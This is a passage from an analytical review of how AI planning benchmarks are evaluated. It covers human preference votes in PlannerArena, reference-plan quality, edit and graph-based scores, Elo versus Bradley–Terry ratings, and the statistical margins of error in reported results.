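| Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct | 51.07 | 54.76 | 61.3 |

The newer Qwen3 model moves ahead because it is much better at questions about planning and physical cause and effect, which the rebalanced version weights more heavily. People also rated it higher, but only by 1.2 points. If the two human scores were swapped, Spearman's correlation would be 0.85 for the original benchmarks and 0.82 for the rebalanced version, reversing the paper's conclusion.

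Other results suggest that a difference of 0.02 is too small to mean anything. For a correlation of 0.83 based on 13 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.5 to 0.95. The difference between the two correlations is less uncertain than that interval implies, because they share the same models and human scores, but the choice of questions alone can change the result by as much as the reported gain. In a smaller sample with the original proportions, the correlation was 0.81 instead of 0.83.

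Rebalancing the questions did not change the benchmark's largest disagreements with people. InternVL-3.5-241B ranks second on both versions but sixth with people, and InternVL-3.5-30B ranks seventh on both but twelfth with people. These two models account for 41 of the 56 points in the rebalanced version's sum of squared rank differences.

The published scores give a rank correlation of just 0.53 between models' results on the planning questions and people's ratings of their plans, compared with 0.88 for questions about finding and identifying objects. With 13 models, this gap could partly be luck too, but it is still a reason not to assume that questions labeled "planning" measure whether a model writes good plans.

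The study does support using a shorter test. The rebalanced version has 85% fewer questions and ranks the models about as well as the full set. For the largest Qwen3 model, it cut the evaluation time from 412.9 hours to 89.4.

### Evidence from generated video

Several benchmarks test models that generate videos of a task instead of written plans. Their results apply only indirectly to written plans, since people who rate a video also react to blurry images and objects that appear from nowhere. But the benchmarks are useful because some compare the same automatic score with both people's opinions and whether a robot can do the task.

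A check against human ratings supported WorldGuide's video judge for the best systems but not for the rest. Four people watched videos from nine models on 18 tasks and rated from 1 to 5 how well each video completed the task. The judge's success rates come from the full test.

| Model | Average human rating | Judge's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| WorldGuide | 2.750 | 33.33% |
| MiniMax-H3 | 2.542 | 29.90% |
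| LTX-2.5 | 2.472 | 7.32% |
| SkyReels | 1.917 | 3.90% |
| Bernini | 1.583 | 1.96% |
| TempAct | 1.444 | 3.98% |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 1.000 | 12.00% |
| Cosmos-Predict2.5 | 1.000 | 11.94% |
| PhysAgent | 1.000 | 8.42% |

Deria and colleagues present the study as an independent validation of the judge. It supports the judge's choice of the top two models, but across all nine, Spearman's correlation between the judge's scores and people's ratings is only 0.22. Three models got the lowest possible rating from every person on every task, yet the judge ranked them third to fifth. Among the seven models below the top two, people rated one model higher than the other in 18 pairs, and in 14 of those the judge gave the higher score to the model people rated lower.

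The disagreement may come partly from the tasks, since people saw only 18 and the judge's figures cover up to 980. The difference between a rating and a yes-or-no verdict is a less likely cause, because the judge's graded score for completed steps ranks the models almost the same way as its success rate. Running the judge on the 162 videos that people watched would be a simple way to check.

*WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared an automatic score with human ratings and simulated robot performance. The score averages 16 measures of video quality, such as sharpness, smooth motion and physical realism. Across 14 models, its correlation with human ratings was 0.825. To test action planning, the researchers used a program to convert each model's predicted video into robot movements, then ran those movements in a simulator. The score's correlation with the success rate was only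 0.360.

The contrast is uncertain because the action-planning test covered only six models and two tasks, and no model succeeded more than 35% of the time on either. With six models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.360 runs from about −0.6 to 0.9, so the true relationship could be strong, absent or negative. The test shows only that a score that matches people's ratings of videos needs separate evidence before anyone uses it to choose a planner.

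*Wow, wo, val! A Comprehensive Embodied World Model Evaluation Turing Test* (Fan, Chi and colleagues, 2026) reports an even closer match with people. Its benchmark, WoW-World-Eval, combines scores for video quality, following instructions, physical realism and planning. Fifteen experts rated more than 1,200 videos, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.93 with the overall score. But how well a scorer matches people depends on what they are asked. In a second study, 13 people tried to tell real videos from generated ones. The correlation between the overall score and how often a model's videos fooled them was 0.679, while the correlation for video quality alone was 0.874.

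Planning has the weakest support of the four parts. Its score comes from 25 examples, and no model got more than 17.27 out of 100. The method, adapted from the robotics benchmark RoboBench, turns the reference plan into a graph of which steps depend on which, so it can accept more than one order of steps.

Fan and colleagues also converted generated videos into movements for a real robot, on nine tasks. Hailuo, a commercial video generator, had the highest overall score (52.55) and the highest planning score, but the robot succeeded only 2.47% of the time with its videos. WoW-wan, a model trained on robot data, had an overall score of 47.66 and a success rate of 40.74%. Across the eight models tested, the correlation between overall score and robot success is about 0.37. These results show that a scorer can match experts' ratings very closely and still give the top rank to a model whose videos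 rarely led to success on a robot. They don't prove that Hailuo plans badly, because a robot can fail when a video shows the right steps but uses movements it can't copy.

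## Whether recorded plans are good enough to score against

A reference plan always has an exact-match success rate of 100%, because it is being compared with itself. In PlannerArena, where human raters choose between two unlabeled plans for the same goal, the reference plans won only 43.6% of their comparisons on COIN and 42.2% on CrossTask, but 69.5% on Ego-Exo4D.

Chen and colleagues take this as evidence of a major problem with the datasets. But each win rate averages results against five opponents, two of which were strong. The reference plans came third of six on COIN and CrossTask, behind VLWM System-2 and Llama-4-Maverick, and second on Ego-Exo4D. If they had lost every COIN comparison with those two systems, they would have won about 73% of their comparisons with the other three. The paper doesn't give results for individual pairings, so the reference plans may have beaten the weaker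 AI plans fairly often.

People often prefer the best AI plans to the recorded ones. This is still a serious fault in plans that serve as the correct answers, because exact matching gives a score of zero to the plans people prefer.

### Missing steps, terse labels and the purpose of the annotations

The floating shelves task in PlannerArena's sample screen comes from COIN. Its reference plan reads "cut shelve, assemble shelve, sand shelve, paint shelve, cut shelve, attach shelve". Llama's plan has eight steps in full sentences. In it, the user cuts the planks to length, sands the cut edges, attaches brackets to the wall, lays the planks on the brackets and secures the planks with screws or nails before decorating and testing.

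Some of the reference plan's faults are in its content. It cuts the shelf twice, the second time after painting, and has no step for putting a support on the wall. The second cut may be accurate, since the person in the video may have trimmed a board that didn't fit, but it is confusing as advice. Chen and colleagues say the closed lists of labels leave the reference plans "frequently incomplete". If the list has no label for fixing a bracket, an annotator can't record that step. The videos also leave steps out. Zhukov and colleagues found that the average CrossTask video is missing 31% of the listed steps.

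The wording of the recorded plans could also explain their losses. "Cut shelve" is misspelled and gives no length, and a rater might reject it before considering whether the step is correct. The AI plans were guided towards a clearer style. The prompt for the general-purpose models asked for clear steps with all the essential information. VLWM learned from plans that Llama had drafted and then revised twice under written rules, which required each action to be one informative instruction and ruled out vague or redundant steps. In one revision, the feedback was to split "prepare the ingredients" for a zucchini curry into washing, peeling and chopping. COIN's labels were not edited in this way.

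COIN's experts wrote their phrases to label videos, not to instruct anyone. Someone who reads "cut shelve" while watching the video can see which board to cut and how long it should be. PlannerArena's raters saw only the footage before the first step, so they read the labels without seeing the steps that would make them clear.

Even an accurate and well-written record can be a poor standard if the person in the video did the job badly. *Beyond Trajectory Similarity* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about surgery. Before cutting a duct during gallbladder removal, surgeons are supposed to confirm that they have identified the anatomy correctly, but studies have found that many don't follow the full procedure. A plan that includes the check would lose marks when scored against a recording in which the surgeon skipped it.

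The reference plans' higher win rate on Ego-Exo4D fits all of these explanations. That dataset's annotators described steps in ordinary language and marked which were essential, and its cameras recorded the activity without cuts. The reference plans also competed against weaker plans there, which makes winning easier. Qwen2.5VL won 38.2% of its comparisons on COIN but only 18.3% on Ego-Exo4D.

### An experiment to separate wording from content

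Researchers could find out how much the wording matters by writing each plan in two styles without changing its steps. For the shelves, the four versions might begin like this:

| Source of the steps | Short labels | Full sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Reference plan | cut shelf, assemble shelf, sand shelf | Cut the shelf. Then put the shelf together. Sand the shelf. |
| AI plan | cut plank, sand edge, attach bracket | Cut the planks to length. Sand the cut edges. Attach the brackets to the wall. |

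If the reference plans still do as badly against AI plans when both are written in full sentences, their content is at fault. If the gap closes, the wording was the main problem. Comparing two versions of the same plan that differ only in wording would measure the effect of style directly.

The rewriting must correct only the grammar of the labels. A sentence such as "Attach the shelf to the wall bracket with screws" would repair the content too. As a safeguard, a second person can turn the sentences back into labels and check that they match the original list. A further version could keep the short labels but have an expert add the missing steps and remove the repeated ones, which would show how much of the loss comes from gaps in the annotations.

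Fluent steps can be wrong. For the goal of using a tapping gun, the plan that VLWM's critic rated best has ten readable steps, but it lists inserting a gun head before removing the old one and ends with filling the tool with disposable scoops.

### Why the two tests can't be correlated

The reference plans have a perfect exact-match score but a mediocre win rate. This doesn't show that people dislike the planners that match recordings most often. To test that, researchers would need both kinds of score for several planners, and VLWM is the only AI planner with results on both VPA and PlannerArena.

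Adding the reference plans gives only two sources to compare. On COIN, the reference plans have a higher success rate than VLWM (100% against 27.9% for three steps) but a lower win rate (43.6% against 87.9%). The correlation between success rate and win rate is therefore −1, but any two points that differ on both measures give a correlation of 1 or −1, whatever the true relationship.

VLWM also produced different outputs in the two tests. For VPA, it gave the next three or four steps using the dataset's labels, and for PlannerArena, it wrote a whole plan in free-form text. A good result on one test is therefore weak evidence of how the same output would have scored on the other.

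The existing votes could answer part of the question. In ten of PlannerArena's 15 pairings, or about 367 of the 550 comparisons, both plans came from AI systems. Each video in these comparisons also has a reference plan. A researcher with the original plans could count how often raters chose the one closer to the reference. A figure near 50% would mean that closeness to the reference is almost useless for predicting which plan people prefer.

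### How many orders a task allows

Better labels would not fix every problem, because one recording can show only one order of steps, even when others would work. *P3IV* (Zhao, Hadji and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of pancake batter, where the cook can add the wet ingredients before or after the dry ones and then whisk.

The number of good orders grows quickly with longer tasks. Suppose putting up a floating shelf takes seven steps. The board must be cut, then sanded, then painted. On the wall, the user marks the position, then drills the holes, then fixes the bracket. The last step is to attach the board to the bracket. The work on the board and the work on the wall don't affect each other, so the user can switch between them at any point. The number of valid orders is the number of ways to choose which three of the first six places go to the board:

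$$\frac{6!}{3!\,3!}=20$$

The seven steps for building a shelf can be arranged in 5,040 ways, 20 of which work. Exact matching against a single recorded plan accepts only one of those 20. A planner that chose among them at random would have an expected success rate of 5%, even though every plan it gave was valid.

Some rejected plans are bad. Afham and colleagues print their planner's five best candidates for several CrossTask tasks and call them all plausible, although only one in each set matches the recording. The alternatives include mistakes a cook would notice, such as swapping the order of flipping a pancake and taking it out of the pan, or pouring water instead of lemon juice when making lemonade. A better score has to accept the 20 shelf plans without also accepting mistakes like these.

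### Edit scores

*RAP* replaces position-by-position matching with an edit score. Let $L(P,R)$ be the smallest number of steps that someone would have to insert, delete or substitute to turn the predicted plan $P$ into the reference plan $R$. The score is:

$$\text{Edit score}=100\times\frac{\max(|P|,|R|)-L(P,R)}{\max(|P|,|R|)}$$

The edit score is mainly useful for comparing plans of different lengths. RAP's planner determines when to end a plan, and without the edit score, a pancake plan that sensibly begins by adding sugar would have every later step in the wrong position. On CrossTask plans of varying length, the basic version of the planner matched 20.3% exactly and had an average edit score of 62.8%.

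The next table gives scores for the shelf example. The reference plan lists all the work on the board first, then the work on the wall, then attaching the board.

| Predicted plan | SR | mAcc | mIoU | Edit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measures the wall first, then follows the reference | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 |
| Does the wall first, then the board | 0 | 14 | 100 | 14 |
| Paints the board before sanding it | 0 | 71 | 100 | 71 |

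The edit score gives credit to the plan with a harmless extra step, which scores zero on mAcc. But it gives 71% to the plan that sands off the fresh paint and 14% to the one that works in a different order. The score depends on how far the steps have moved, so moving a whole block of steps lowers it more than swapping two neighboring steps, even when only the swap does damage.

Li and colleagues tested similar scores on plans for gastric bypass surgery. Two experienced surgeons wrote rules based on the conventions of an existing collection of 140 recorded operations. The rules state which steps each phase requires, which it allows and which must come before others. The researchers assembled 191 sequences that obey the rules and 199 that break them, compared each with the standard order for its phase, and counted a score of at least 0.7 as acceptance.

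| Score | Valid plans accepted | Invalid plans rejected | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | 18.8% | 89.9% | 54% |
| Overlap of steps | 40.3% | 71.4% | 56% |
| Relative order | 93.2% | 17.1% | 55% |

Random guessing would average 50%. Edit distance rejects almost every plan that departs from the standard order. Relative order, which checks whether pairs of steps come in the same order in both plans, accepts almost every plan, including those with harmful repetitions.

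The percentages depend on the 0.7 threshold. Under RAP's formula, swapping two neighboring steps counts as two edits, so one harmless swap would put any plan of six steps or fewer below 0.7. A lower threshold would accept more valid plans, but also more invalid ones. The percentages would also be different for mistakes that planners make in a kitchen, because surgery has stricter rules than cooking and the researchers constructed the invalid plans deliberately.

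### Scores over a distribution of plans

Zhao and colleagues use all the plans in the test videos that have the same start, goal and length, instead of one reference plan. For each start and goal, they draw 1,500 plans from their planner and compare them with the recorded plans. Mode recall is the share of distinct recorded plans that the planner produces at least once. Mode precision is the share of the planner's plans that match any recorded plan.

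They also compare how common each plan is, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $P(\pi)$ is the share of recordings that follow plan $\pi$ and $Q(\pi)$ is the share of the planner's attempts that do, its usual form is:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{\pi}P(\pi)\ln\frac{P(\pi)}{Q(\pi)}$$

The divergence is zero when the shares are identical and grows as they differ more. Suppose six of ten people add the wet ingredients first and four add the dry first. A planner that produces each order half the time has a divergence of 0.02. One that puts the wet ingredients first 99% of the time has a divergence of 1.18, because it almost never produces an order that 40% of people use.

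On four-step CrossTask plans, Zhao and colleagues' planner had a divergence of 3.50, compared with 4.47 for a version that always gives the same answer. Its mode recall was 46.6% against 37.3%. Its mode precision was 18.6% against 17.2%, so more than four in five of its plans matched no recording. Some of those plans may have been good, but the test videos can't show whether they were.

Collecting enough videos to cover every valid plan would be difficult. If people chose among the 20 shelf orders with equal probability, it would take about 72 recordings on average to see each order once. Real habits are uneven, so seeing the rarer orders would take more recordings. COIN has about 66 videos per task, and researchers keep most of them for training. Ye and colleagues, whose benchmark accepts any of several recorded answers, acknowledge that some answers outside the annotated set may be valid.

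The KL divergence also rewards a planner for matching how often people do things, which is a drawback for an assistant because a user needs only one good plan. The planner that nearly always starts with the wet ingredients gives every user good advice, yet it scores much worse than the one that alternates. If four in ten people forgot to heat the pan, a planner would get its best score by leaving that step out of four in ten plans.

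These scores have not become standard. *CI w/o TN* (Li, 2024) describes them as part of the evaluation, but its results tables contain only SR, mAcc and mIoU. It also suggests replacing the single list of steps with a flow graph that can represent many valid plans.

### Graphs of required orderings

*RoboBench* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses such graphs to grade plans for robots. People annotate each reference plan with arrows. An arrow from one step to another means the first must come before the second. Steps with no chain of arrows between them can happen in either order. For the shelf, six arrows represent all 20 valid orders: two for the board, two for the wall, and one from the last step of each to the plan's final step.

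A model judge then gives two marks out of ten. For node correctness, it counts how many of the reference steps $V^*$ have a match among the predicted steps $\hat V$, with the same skill, object and details. For task completion, it works through the plan in words, starting from a picture of the scene. It checks whether each action is possible at that point and records which milestones the plan reaches, such as an open drawer. If $S^*$ is the set of required milestones and $\hat S$ the set reached, the marks and the final score are:

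$$\text{Node}=\left\lfloor 10\,\frac{|V^*\cap\hat V|}{|V^*|}\right\rfloor\qquad \text{Completion}=\left\lfloor 10\,\frac{|\hat S|}{|S^*|}\right\rfloor\qquad \text{Score}=\frac{\text{Node}+\text{Completion}}{20}$$

The brackets mean rounding down. The plan that does the wall before the board now gets full marks, as it would under only one of the earlier scores, mIoU.

Giving the judge the graph addresses a weakness that Li and colleagues found in the surgical test. Their model judges received descriptions of the steps but not the surgeons' rules. Gemini 3 Pro accepted 99.5% of the valid plans but caught only 11.3% of those whose only fault was the order of the steps. GPT-5.2 accepted 97.4% and caught 18.3%. One faulty plan injected dye for a leak test before clamping the bowel, so the dye would have escaped. A ChatGPT model approved it because all the steps were there. Claude 4.5 Sonnet caught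 80.3% of the order errors but also rejected 38.2% of the valid plans. Newer models may do better, but explicit rules reduce how much a judge has to infer.

Luo and colleagues report a correlation of 0.83 between their scores and human judgments, compared with 0.73 for a model judge that rates plans on general criteria. The human raters were asked to consider the same graphs used for the scores, so the shared graphs may explain part of the agreement. If a graph wrongly rules out a good order of steps, a plan that follows that order may lose marks in both the scores and the human judgments.

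Plans that fail can also score well. Suppose a shelf plan leaves out the bracket but is otherwise correct, and each step has one milestone. Six of the seven steps match, which gives 8 out of 10. Without the bracket, the board can't be attached and the shelf never goes up. The plan therefore misses both the bracket and board milestones, and reaching five of seven gives 7 out of 10. Its final score is 75%.

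Missing reference steps can raise scores further. Luo and colleagues deleted 5% of the steps from 30 reference plans and graded three models again. GPT-5 rose from 66.6 to 75.0 and overtook Claude, which fell from 70.3 to 65.5. They explain that a plan is easier to complete when the reference has fewer milestones. Graphs built from COIN or CrossTask labels would be missing steps from the start. They would still exclude a different method, such as hanging the shelf with adhesive strips, unless an annotator had thought of it.

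Human scores are another reason for caution. On a sample of the questions, people averaged 54.5 for planning, lower than 14 of the 18 AI models. One possible cause is that node correctness does not penalize extra steps, so a long plan has more chances to match the reference. People may also have described the same work in fewer or different steps.

The planning score also doesn't reliably show whether a model has used the pictures of the scene. GPT-5.4 scored 73.7 without them and 70.9 with them. Luo and colleagues compared scores on other parts of the benchmark, such as perception, with the performance in simulation of robot controllers built from the same models. They didn't do this for planning, so there is no direct evidence that plans with higher scores lead to more completed tasks.

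## How much a few hundred votes can show

The evidence that people often prefer AI plans to recorded ones comes from five raters and 550 comparisons. Chen and colleagues published win rates, Elo scores and a measure of how often the raters agreed, but no margins of error. The margins and adjusted scores below are rough calculations from those figures and do not appear in the paper.

### How often the raters agreed

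Three of the raters judged the same set of comparisons, which let the researchers measure how often they agreed. The set contained 90 comparisons according to the main text and 100 according to the appendix. Raw agreement was 72.22%, and Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.63.

These figures fit together if all three raters picked the same plan in 65 of 90 comparisons, since 65/90 is 72.22%. No whole number out of 100 gives that percentage, so 90 is probably the right size. The raters had to choose one of two plans, so in the other 25 comparisons they must have split two to one. In a two-to-one split, only one of the three possible pairs of raters agrees. The average agreement between two raters is therefore:

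$$\bar P=\frac{65\times 1+25\times\frac{1}{3}}{90}=0.815$$

Two people choosing at random would agree half the time, so the chance level $P_e$ is 0.5, and:

$$\kappa=\frac{\bar P-P_e}{1-P_e}=\frac{0.815-0.5}{1-0.5}=0.63$$

The raters were unanimous on 72% of comparisons, and any two raters agreed about 81% of the time. Chen and colleagues call this substantial agreement, the usual label for a kappa between 0.61 and 0.80. With only 90 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for kappa runs from about 0.51 to 0.75, so the true level could also be in the range usually labeled moderate.

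Raters probably agreed more often on easy comparisons than the average suggests, and less often on hard ones. One of the plans for cooking rice that VLWM's critic rated worst includes the step "Analytical balance assessment", and raters would have little trouble agreeing to reject it. They may have agreed much less often about two sensible plans, but the paper doesn't break agreement down by pairing.

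Disagreement among raters can also make the gaps between sources look smaller than they are. If every disagreement were a random mistake, each rater would have picked the generally preferred plan about 90% of the time. A win rate of 88% would then mean that a large panel would favor the source's plan in about 98% of comparisons. This correction does not apply if the raters disagreed because they wanted different things from a plan.

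### Margins of error on the win rates

Each comparison involves two of the six sources, so 550 comparisons spread evenly over three datasets give each source about 61 per dataset. For a win rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{61}}\approx 0.125$$

The margin is about 12 points either way, narrowing to about 8 points for a win rate near 88%. A gap between two sources is less certain than either win rate alone. On a single dataset, the gap has to be roughly 15 to 19 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The table applies this to the main gaps.

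| Dataset | Larger than the margin | Within the margin |
|---|---|---|
| COIN | VLWM System-2 over Llama (21 points); Llama over reference plans (23) | Reference plans over the three weakest AI sources (5 to 10) |
| CrossTask | Llama over VLWM System-2 (19); VLWM System-2 over reference plans (28) | Reference plans over the three weakest AI sources (5 to 15) |
| Ego-Exo4D | VLWM System-2 over reference plans (18) | Reference plans over Llama (12) |

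The votes therefore support the finding that raters preferred the best AI plans to the reference plans on all three datasets. They also support the finding that the reference plans did better on Ego-Exo4D than on COIN, because the 26-point difference in win rate exceeds the margin of error of about 17 points.

Chen and colleagues also say that the reference plans on COIN and CrossTask were "barely better" than the weakest models. There are too few votes to establish that. On COIN, the reference plans finished 10 points ahead of PerceptionLM, but the true difference could be anything from 8 points behind to 29 points ahead.

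These margins assume that every vote is independent, which is optimistic. If the five raters shared the work equally, one person's unusual tastes could affect a fifth of the votes. More votes from the same five people would narrow the margins without showing what anyone else prefers. It is also unclear whether the 550 votes include those on the shared set. If they do, they cover only 370 different comparisons, because three people judged the same 90.

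### Why more wins can come with a lower Elo score

Across the three datasets, the reference plans won an average of 51.8% of their comparisons and the highest-cost version of VLWM won 40.4%, yet the reference plans' Elo score was 40 points lower. The order of individual votes can explain this, but the order of the datasets alone cannot, because the reference plans were ahead on all three.

Recent votes count for more than old ones, so a source can win more comparisons than its opponent and still finish with a lower score. Suppose A and B start at 1000 points with $K=32$, the setting PlannerArena used. If A wins the first four comparisons and B wins the next three, A finishes with 998 points and B with 1002. The effect of a vote on a source's score in PlannerArena would halve after roughly 15 to 20 further comparisons involving that source. Each source took part in about 183 comparisons, so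 the last few dozen largely determined its final score.

Szczecinski (2026), in *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians*, shows that the usual Elo formula approximates a statistical fit while going through the results only once. A larger $K$ gets the scores to the right region faster but leaves them noisier. *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems* (2024) proves that the scores keep moving around the true strengths however many games people play, and that this spread disappears only as $K$ approaches zero. For votes in random order, the standard deviation of the gap between two scores is approximately:

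$$\sqrt{\frac{400K}{\ln 10}}=\sqrt{\frac{400\times 32}{2.303}}\approx 75\text{ points}$$

The 40-point lead over the reference plans is about half a standard deviation, so it is not evidence that people preferred the highest-cost plans.

*Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates the same problem with simulated votes. In one test, model A was set to beat model B 51% of the time, but a single sequence of votes with $K=16$ put B 41 points ahead. Averaging the scores over 100 random orders put A 7 points ahead. Similarly, with real votes, the ranking depended on the order of the votes and on $K$ when two models split their comparisons 51 to 49, but it was the same under every setting when one model won 64%. The researchers recommend averaging over at least 100 orders.

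Elo scores for language models in programming contests have a related problem. *When Elo Lies* (2026) reports drastically different scores for the same model depending on the order of its submissions and the choice of contests.

### Fitting all the votes at once

The Bradley–Terry model avoids the problem of order. It gives each source a strength $\beta$ and predicts the chance that A beats B as:

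$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_A-\beta_B)}}$$

A computer then finds the strengths that make the full set of votes most probable, regardless of the order of the votes. Researchers set the average strength to zero and convert each strength $\beta$ to the familiar Elo scale with $1000+400\beta/\ln 10$. Chatbot Arena used Elo at first and later switched to this model.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) calls Bradley–Terry more robust than Elo but notes that it requires a fair sample of comparisons and that every source must be linked to every other, directly or through shared opponents. PlannerArena is well suited to Bradley–Terry because the researchers paired all six sources with one another.

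When all sources meet equally often, the Bradley–Terry ranking is the same as the ranking by total wins. That makes it possible to estimate the scores from the published win rates alone:

| Source | Average win rate | Published Elo | Estimated Bradley–Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLWM System-2 | 82.1% | 1261 | 1240 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 71.1% | 1099 | 1150 |
| Reference plans | 51.8% | 952 | 1010 |
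| VLWM, highest-cost plans | 40.4% | 992 | 930 |
| Qwen2.5VL | 30.4% | 974 | 860 |
| PerceptionLM | 25.0% | 721 | 820 |

The estimates are approximate because the pairings were not perfectly even. With equal numbers of comparisons, the six win rates on each dataset would add up to 300%, but they add up to 304.0%, 301.2% and 297.6%. The researchers prepared a balanced pool of 3,500 comparisons, but the 550 that raters judged were probably slightly unbalanced.

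The reference plans rise from fifth to third. Qwen2.5VL drops from 22 points above them to about 150 below. VLWM System-2's lead over Llama shrinks from 162 points to about 90, which lowers its expected share of wins against Llama from 72% to 63%.

A Bradley–Terry fit still needs margins of error, and averaging Elo scores over many orders doesn't provide them, since every order contains the same 550 votes. The usual method is the bootstrap, and Seminara and colleagues used this kind of random redrawing for their planners' scores. A computer draws 550 votes at random from the originals, with replacement, and refits the model. It does this 1,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results give an interval for each score. A rough calculation suggests that the gap between two scores in the middle of the table would have a margin of about 75 points either way. The reference plans' estimated lead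 of 80 points over the highest-cost plans would barely exceed that.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI Arena*, used the bootstrap in a study of language models trained by AI agents. In the first round, they rated 11 models from 795 votes, about 145 per model, which is fewer than PlannerArena's 183 per source. The second round had 1,096 votes, and a reference model built by NVIDIA beat the runner-up in 99.5% of the bootstrap samples. After the researchers adjusted for answer length and formatting, a model trained by GPT-6 Astra had the top score but beat NVIDIA's in only 58% of samples, so they called the two tied, though a list of scores without intervals would have shown a winner.

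*3D GameDev Arena* (2026), in which people vote between computer games built by AI, presents its results in another useful format. It converts each Bradley–Terry strength into an expected win rate against an average opponent and lists the raw win rate beside it. A large difference between the two would show that some systems had faced easier opponents.

Bradley–Terry rankings can also depend on very few votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) presents a way to search for a small set of votes whose removal would change which models are at the top. Anyone with PlannerArena's original votes could run the same check.

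### The claim of a 27% improvement

Chen and colleagues report a 27% improvement in Elo score, but this figure compares the critic's best choices with its worst, and the percentage depends on the arbitrary starting score. The gap of 269 points, an expected win rate of 82%, is more informative. Its standard deviation is 75 points, so the gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 120 to 415 points, for a win rate between 67% and 92%. The estimated Bradley–Terry gap is about 310 points, an expected win rate of 86%. By any of these figures, raters clearly preferred the critic's best choices to its worst.

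Even a sound conversion may be slightly off for two versions of one system. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) found in 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley–Terry predicts. They suggest that people comparing near-copies focus on the few details that differ. VLWM's best and worst plans come from the same model, so the true win rate between them could be higher than 82%, although they often differ in more than details. The result of their roughly 37 direct comparisons would be better evidence than any conversion, but the VLWM paper doesn't include it.

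The benefit of searching depends on how good VLWM's plans are without it, and raters never saw those plans. If a plan written without searching fell halfway between the critic's worst and best plans on the Elo scale, the plan found by searching would win about 68% of comparisons with it. If the worst plans are unusually bad, the plan written without searching would be closer to the best, and at three-quarters of the way from worst to best, the plan found by searching would win only 60%.

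The critic's worst choices vary a lot in quality. Its worst plan for making beef tacos begins with the garbled step "Add959 existing ingredients to the slow cooker", but the one for replacing a SIM card is usable: eject the tray, take it out, put the card in and push the tray back. Without votes on ordinary plans, there is no way to tell how they would compare.

Researchers would need about 190 comparisons between searched and ordinary plans to have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 60%, and about 780 for a true win rate of 55%. PlannerArena had about 37 comparisons for each pairing, which is enough to detect only large differences.

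### Length and style in pairwise votes

Better statistics can show how reliably people prefer one source, but not why. In votes between chatbots, part of the reason is presentation. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had people and language models compare deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

The organization behind Chatbot Arena tried to separate style from content in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). Its method, called style control, adds the differences in style between two answers to the Bradley–Terry model:

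$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_A-\beta_B+\gamma_1 z_1+\gamma_2 z_2+\cdots)}}$$

Each $z$ measures how much the answers differ in one feature, such as length or the number of headings, and each $\gamma$ is the effect of that feature on the vote. The strengths $\beta$ then describe what people would prefer if the answers had the same style. Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient eight times that of any formatting feature. After the adjustment, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the method to emoji and emotional tone.

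In RSI Arena, Huang and colleagues found that the longer answer won 72% of the votes that had a winner. That share was 57% when the answers were nearly equal in length and 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long as the other.

Style control can also remove something people are right to value, since a longer answer may be more complete. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, examined this using about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website for comparing chatbots. Answers that were longer, used bold text or had a more varied vocabulary tended to win more often. Adjusting for these and other features moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places, but it did not bring the ranking closer to independent tests of ability. The adjusted ranking had a rank correlation of 0.64 with one broad index of capabilities, compared with 0.72 for the unadjusted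 ranking. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings.

PlannerArena shows every plan as a plain numbered list, so bold text and headings can't affect the vote, but length and wording can. In the floating shelves example, the reference plan has 12 words and Llama's has 65. Voters comparing chatbot answers would usually favor the longer one when the difference is that large, but someone who has to carry out the steps of a plan may prefer a short list.

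Applying style control to PlannerArena's votes would be difficult. RSI Arena's first round had 795 votes, which were too few to estimate the effect of length precisely (the 95% interval for the length coefficient ran from −0.04 to 0.37), and PlannerArena has fewer. If the reference plans are nearly always terse and the AI plans nearly always longer, the votes also provide little data for a style-control model to separate a dislike of short plans from a dislike of the reference plans. The rewriting experiment with short labels and full sentences would answer the question more directly.

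### Benchmarks without margins of error

Chen and colleagues report no margins of error for their benchmark results either. On three-step CrossTask plans, VLWM matched the recording in 13.5% of cases and VidAssist in 12.0%. Even if all 4,123 CrossTask questions were independent, the margin on that difference would be about 1.4 points. Many questions come from the same video, so the true margin is probably wider. VLWM's 1.5-point lead is so small that it is less secure than the raters' large preference for VLWM System-2 over the reference plans, even though the benchmark has several times as many questions as PlannerArena has votes.

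PlannerArena also reduced other kinds of error by using a practice round, unlabeled plans and balanced pairings. More votes would have reduced the error that remained. Quadrupling the number of votes halves the margin of error, so if raters had judged all 3,500 comparisons in the pool, the margin on a single win rate would have been about 5 points instead of 12.

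## Whether people prefer the plans that help them

PlannerArena's raters chose the plan they would prefer to follow but never followed it. Their votes are evidence that a plan is useful only if people can tell in advance which plan will work for them. Testing this requires having the same people choose between plans and then use one.

Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, tested whether people prefer the plans that help them answer mathematics and trivia questions. They found that the preferred plans were barely more likely to help than the alternatives.

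### Choosing a plan, then using one at random

The researchers built a website called Planorama, where 126 people answered 300 questions. Half were mathematics word problems and half were trivia questions that require several facts, such as where the first tsar was born. They kept only questions that GPT-4o had got wrong without a plan. For each question, one of four language models wrote two plans of about three steps each. The models had to vary the strategy, level of detail and number of steps, and could not reveal the answer.

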